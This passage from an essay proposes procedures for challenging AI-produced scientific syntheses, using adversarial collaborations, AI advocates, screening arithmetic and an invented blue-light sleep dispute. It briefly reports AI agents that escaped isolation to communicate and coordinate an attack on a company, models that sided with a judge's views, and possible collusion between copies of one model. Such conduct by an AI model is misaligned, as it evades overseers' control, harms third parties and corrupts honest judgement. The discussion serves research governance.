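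McQueen raised two objections. First, it is unclear what the probabilities apply to. If a lasting self moves from state to state, then when someone is duplicated, only one copy would have a self. If a self is only a bundle of connected states, something has to connect them, and the theory has removed the physical world that could do so. Second, a Boltzmann brain might carry unconscious traces of its surroundings, much as an insect's nervous system may register a table's edge before the insect falls. Its disintegration would then be predictable, so the formula would not make it improbable.

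Müller answered that the theory needs no self beyond the states, and that physicists use quantum theory successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean. He replied to the second objection that a brain formed by chance would be almost uncorrelated with its surroundings, so nothing in its state could predict what happens next. But he accepted that the first point needs more work, because his theory, unlike quantum theory, often can't appeal to repeated experiments. The two men recorded both objections as valid reasons for further clarification, left the theory's postulates unchanged and declared the collaboration a success.

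That verdict deserves some caution, because they defined success themselves and name a mediator only for the other project. But the supervised restatement in step 2 would be useful against an AI-produced consensus, since a critic who first has to state the conclusion fairly will not waste months attacking a misreading. An AI system could help write the defence, but the advocate would still have to be a person or institution.

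### A shared account that stays open to challenge

Seskir (2026), in *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science*, imagines a research community that keeps one AI-supported account of its field and revises it as objections arrive. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has built such a system.

In Seskir's example, two studies seem to disagree about the effects of an intervention. One researcher has an AI agent reconstruct each study's assumptions, while a colleague examines how the studies measured their outcomes. They find that the comparison treated different populations as equivalent, and further analysis shows that this explains the disagreement. The community debates whether to narrow the claim or commission a new study. Editors or an agreed group of specialists then revise the account and record why, leaving the original studies unchanged. Contributors can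 challenge the revision.

This would correct the text people consult, which the four formats do not guarantee. Parts of it already exist. For example, MetaROR publishes open reviews of research about science, with the authors' responses and links to revised versions. But Seskir leaves each community to decide how to settle a challenge, so the proposal still needs a test and a judge. It would also need continuous work from reviewers, and an account that looks complete could discourage people from asking what it omits.

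The outcome would depend on who owned the account. Seskir considers publishers, scholarly associations or universities, public funders and AI companies as possible owners, and thinks direct control by an AI company is the least attractive choice. One firm could then control both the strongest models and the place where researchers discuss them. A community could buy AI services from a company while keeping ownership of its account and the right to move it to another provider.

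*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) adds rules for a record that AI agents help to write. The record should distinguish a claim's publication from its current standing, and link each correction to later work that relied on the claim. Authors should be able to appeal to independent reviewers, and critics should earn rewards for substantive challenges. Törnberg runs an experimental journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, which records the model behind each contribution and logs decisions publicly. He presents it as an illustration, reports no results from it, and regards his principles as hypotheses that need testing.

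### Rival theories with AI advocates

Researchers have also tried giving the adversaries' roles to AI systems. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026), AI agents represented three theories of how people sort things into categories. The agents proposed experiments for which their theories predicted different results, and the system ran the most informative one. A program that followed one of the theories generated the answers in place of human participants, so the researchers knew which theory should win.

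The right theory always won when the answers contained no random errors. With errors, one theory still won at every noise level, but another, which says that people learn rules and memorise the exceptions, could no longer win once more than 10% of the answers were random. Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that the software that turns theories into programs wrote better programs for the other two theories. A challenger whose theory is hard for an AI system to express could lose for the same reason.

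A related system, AutoCog, ran its experiments on people. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) used it to study how people choose between two products when they know several experts' ratings and how reliable each expert is. AI agents advocated two theories, designed experiments for which the theories made different predictions, and ran each experiment on about 25 people recruited online. An AI arbiter compared the predictions with people's choices, another agent revised or replaced the weaker theory, and the cycle repeated.

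In one run, AutoCog started with two established theories and discarded both within two cycles. After five cycles it favoured a new theory, that a difference between low ratings matters more than an equal difference between high ratings. The researchers then preregistered three predictions and tested them on new participants. When one product had a one-point advantage at the low end of the scale and the other had the same advantage at the high end, people chose the product with the low-end advantage 58% of the time, clearly more than half. In another test, raising all the ratings by the same amount should have weakened people's preference. The preference fell from 77.4% to 74.5%. This drop passed the planned one-sided test (p = 0.036), but its 95% confidence interval included zero. Jagadish and colleagues count all three predictions as confirmed, but this last result needs repeating.

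AutoCog's agents dropped their theories far more readily than human proponents do. But one language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, played every role, including the arbiter, and people had decided which experiments and kinds of theory were possible. A critic who thought the task itself was misconceived could not have said so within the system. AutoCog is also handicapped as a way to challenge received opinion because, in simulations, it recovered familiar strategies more easily than some unusual ones, which needed 20 cycles instead of five.

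### An invented dispute

These parts can be combined into one procedure. Suppose that AI agents have run 140 studies of screen filters that remove blue light in the evening. An AI-written synthesis concludes that the filters do not help adults fall asleep sooner, and a national health agency stops recommending them. Elena Marsh, a nurse who studies shift workers, notices that the agents recruited only people with regular bedtimes, because irregular sleep records are harder to analyse. The agents made this reasonable choice in every study, so the agreement among the studies is no evidence about her patients.

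Marsh files a challenge. Anyone may file one at any time, under a pseudonym if they wish, but they have to name the claim, the suspected error and a result that would make them withdraw the challenge. If the challenge passes a screening, the agency has to name a person to defend the conclusion, because the agency adopted it. If the agency refuses, the synthesis carries a notice that nobody will defend it.

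The next stage is a short red-team review. Three paid critics, using AI systems from different developers, examine the studies' data and code before reading the conclusions. They confirm Marsh's point for 131 studies and find that the other nine included too few irregular sleepers to show anything. If the agents had recruited irregular sleepers but left them out of the analysis, rerunning the code might have settled the dispute. Since there are no usable data on them, the dispute needs an experiment.

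Marsh and the defender choose a statistician as arbiter. Two AI systems debate the evidence to find the crux, without reaching a verdict. The crux is whether filters work differently in people whose body clocks keep shifting. The parties agree to give each of 2,400 adults with irregular bedtimes either a real filter or a fake one that looks real, and to use a wrist sensor to measure how long they take to fall asleep. Both accept that a benefit of less than three minutes would not matter. The defender expects a benefit below three minutes, Marsh expects about eight, and each states how confident they are.

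The arbiter checks that the experiment can tell these predictions apart. If the time people take to fall asleep has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the margin of error for a comparison of two groups of 1,200 is:

1.96 × 20 × √(2 / 1,200) ≈ 1.6 minutes

Marsh wins if the whole 95% confidence interval is above three minutes, and the defender wins if all of it is below. If the interval includes three minutes, the test is inconclusive and each side may propose one more test. Outsiders get a month to criticise the plan, because both sides may share a mistaken assumption, as Kahneman and Killingsworth did about the income threshold. A journal then accepts the study in principle.

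A laboratory that had no part in the synthesis collects the data and sends them straight to a public repository. The real filter helps people fall asleep 5.2 minutes sooner, with an interval from 3.6 to 6.8. Marsh therefore wins, although she expected a larger benefit. The parties publish a joint article with separate discussions. The curators of the synthesis limit its conclusion to people with regular bedtimes, add a permanent notice and flag later work that relied on the broader claim. The agency must revise its advice or explain publicly why it will not. If the benefit had been half a minute, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.1, the challenge would be recorded as a failure, and a later challenger would need a new argument.

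Researchers have used most of these stages separately, but nobody has combined them. The duties to name a defender and to revise the synthesis are untested, and somebody would have to enforce them. A journal could make them a condition of publishing a synthesis, and a health agency could do the same for relying on one. If Marsh had objected to how the synthesis defined insomnia, the parties could have used McQueen and Müller's template instead of the experiment.

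### Screening the challenges

A procedure open to everyone will attract more challenges than anyone can hear. Suppose that 500 arrive and 25 are sound. A screener passes 80% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones, which means 20 sound challenges and about 48 unsound ones. The share of sound challenges among those that get a hearing is:

(0.8 × 25) / (0.8 × 25 + 0.1 × 475) = 20 / 67.5 ≈ 30%

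The screener judges most challenges correctly, but seven in ten of those heard are unsound because so many unsound challenges were submitted. Five sound challenges never get a hearing. The table shows how a second screener with the same error rates could change these results if the two make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Sound challenges heard | Unsound challenges heard | Share of hearings that are sound |
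|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| One screener | 20 | about 48 | 30% |
| Both screeners must approve | 16 | about 5 | 77% |
| Everyone rejected appeals to the second screener | 24 | about 90 | 21% |

If each hearing began with a check at the ERROR programme's top reviewing fee of 1,000 Swiss francs, the checks would cost about 68,000 francs with one screener. Requiring two approvals would reduce the cost to about 21,000 francs but reject nine of the 25 sound challenges. Allowing appeals would raise it to about 114,000 francs but reject only one sound challenge. The appeals are probably worth paying for when a conclusion affects medical treatment. If both screeners ran on the same model and made identical mistakes, adding the second would change nothing under either rule.

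AI makes challenges easy to file, so the screener could receive many more unsound ones. If there were 5,000 challenges and still only 25 were sound, the same screener would pass 20 sound and about 498 unsound challenges, and only 4% of hearings would concern a real error.

Software maintainers have already faced such a flood. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used free program for transferring data. The project closed its bug bounty in February 2026 after months of worthless AI-written reports. In March it changed how it took reports, and Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk had almost stopped by April. Nearly all the reports still involved AI, but 15 to 16% identified a confirmed vulnerability, the same share as before the flood or slightly more. The new difficulty was that reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026),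 Stenberg said the project was receiving more than one report a day, often long and detailed, and that he was working more than ever before.

If 15% of the 500 challenges were sound, the screener would pass 60 sound and about 43 unsound ones, so most hearings would be worthwhile, but there would be over 100 of them. A maintainer can often confirm a bug by running the program, whereas checking a scientific challenge may require an experiment like Marsh's. Organisers would have to merge duplicates, which AI systems produce in large numbers, and start with the challenges on which a decision depends. They could also borrow Törnberg's credit system, which requires people to review others' work before submitting their own. This would reduce the number of submissions, though Törnberg warns that it could encourage superficial reviews and keep some people out.

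According to *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, AI systems that assess papers and grant proposals may reward them for resembling past work. An AI screener might therefore pass sound challenges least often when they contradict the consensus. Organisers could measure this by slipping in old objections that later proved correct, with recognisable details changed, and counting how many the screener passes. Auditing a random tenth of the rejected challenges would be less informative, because those 43 or so challenges would include only 0.5 sound ones on average.

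### Difficulties, and what can be said in reply

The arbiter may understand the subject less well than the parties, especially if both use powerful AI systems. That matters less in this procedure than in a debate, where the judge has to decide who is right. Marsh's arbiter needs to know only whether the laboratory followed the plan and which side of three minutes the interval falls on. A statistician can judge both without knowing how light affects sleep. Lack of expertise matters more at the design stage, when two AI advisers can agree on a bad test and the arbiter may not notice. The month of outside criticism helps, and so does a comparison with a known answer. For example, if the laboratory also gave some participants caffeine and the sensors failed to detect that they fell asleep later, the arbiter would declare the test void.

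The defenders may also have far more computing power and data. Whoever produced 140 studies can answer an objection with another 50, more than the challenger has time to read. Equal budgets and page limits for both sides would prevent this during the contest. Access is harder to equalise. OpenAI published its October 2026 mathematical manuscripts without releasing the model that wrote them, so a critic could not question the model. Seskir notes that when the company later invited academic groups to work on its results, it acknowledged that choosing the first conveners affected who got early access. A synthesis should therefore count as settled only if outsiders can examine its data, code and records of the agents' work without the producer's permission. When privacy rules forbid this, an independent body could run the challenger's analysis on the data and release only the results.

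An AI challenger has no reputation to lose and may have no view of its own. Listeners take assigned dissent less seriously than sincere dissent, and a model may also tend to agree with its audience. In a 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, models chose which side of a question to defend before a judge whose described opinions conflicted with their own, and they tended to take the judge's side. An AI that chooses its own objections might therefore avoid those that would be unwelcome to an arbiter who accepts the consensus.

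An AI challenger's lack of a stake in the outcome matters little for errors that anyone can check, such as a miscoded variable. For broader objections, organisers could question several models privately and recruit those whose answers already cast doubt on the conclusion. A person should also sign each AI challenge and take responsibility for it. Lacking a stake can even help, since AutoCog's agents drop theories that fail. But an AI challenger's concession shows only that one system stopped arguing, so it should never close a case without a test.

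If one developer supplies the models on both sides of a dispute, it has a commercial interest in the result, and copies of its model might cooperate as well as share blind spots. Törnberg begins with the July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages and coordinated an attack on another company. He recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each assessment before the reviewers see one another's.

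If AI-written conclusions become training data for later models, a synthesis would help train the systems people use to challenge it, and correlated errors could become more common. New measurements are the best protection, because they don't come from any model's training. Marsh's objection came from knowing patients the agents had never recruited.

Finally, an official channel can keep dissent from having any effect. The US State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both have one for staff who disagree with a policy or a technical decision. A reviewer of these channels told Federal News Network that staff seldom use them. Some feared retaliation, but most thought that an objection would make no difference. The reviewers found few cases in which one had led to a change or a serious reconsideration. An institution with such a channel can still say that it welcomes disagreement,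 and can use the procedure as a reason to dismiss critics who go elsewhere.

POGO's *New Report Finds Policy Dissent Channels for Federal Workers Fall Short*, from a US watchdog group, recommends anonymous objections, a right to appeal against a rejection, and published figures on how often staff use a dissent channel and whether they report retaliation. The US nuclear regulator has revised its programme for staff objections so that each one takes much less time, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*. A quicker process might encourage more people to object, or it might leave less time to consider their objections.

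These remedies would help, but they would not overcome the belief that objecting is pointless. To overcome it, a successful objection must have a consequence that the defenders can't refuse, which is why Marsh's procedure requires the curators to revise the synthesis. Critics should also be free to object outside the procedure. Arslan, Bennedsen and the other critics of the income study published their objections uninvited, and a formal procedure should not become a reason to ignore such people.

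### Human, AI and mixed challengers

Human challengers can know things that were never published, as Marsh did, and others can take their views seriously. They are also slow and expensive, and may suffer for criticising powerful people. AI challengers can examine all 140 studies in the time a person needs for one, but they tend to treat missing evidence as evidence against a claim and can produce an unlimited number of weak objections.

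A team of humans and AI should do better than either alone, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. In the 2024 experiment on reproducing social science, researchers who could use ChatGPT found fewer major errors than those without it. The result might well differ with today's coding agents. A new trial should compare humans, AI and mixed teams on studies with known errors, and count false alarms as well as errors found.

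How a team divides the work probably matters as much as which model it uses. Seskir describes a mathematician, Robert Lipshitz, who used a $20-a-month Claude subscription to return to questions he had set aside. The models did much of the research, and he spent 50 to 100 hours checking and rewriting the proofs. The subscription cost little compared with his time, so a fund for challengers would do better to pay for people's time than for computing power.

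A person on such a team could also write down their objections before consulting an AI system, so that its account of the literature doesn't shape what they look for. The system could then search for evidence against each objection, and a model from another developer could check the results. Marsh, for example, would raise her doubt about shift workers, the AI system would check the recruitment rules in 140 studies, and she would read a sample of those studies herself before signing the challenge.
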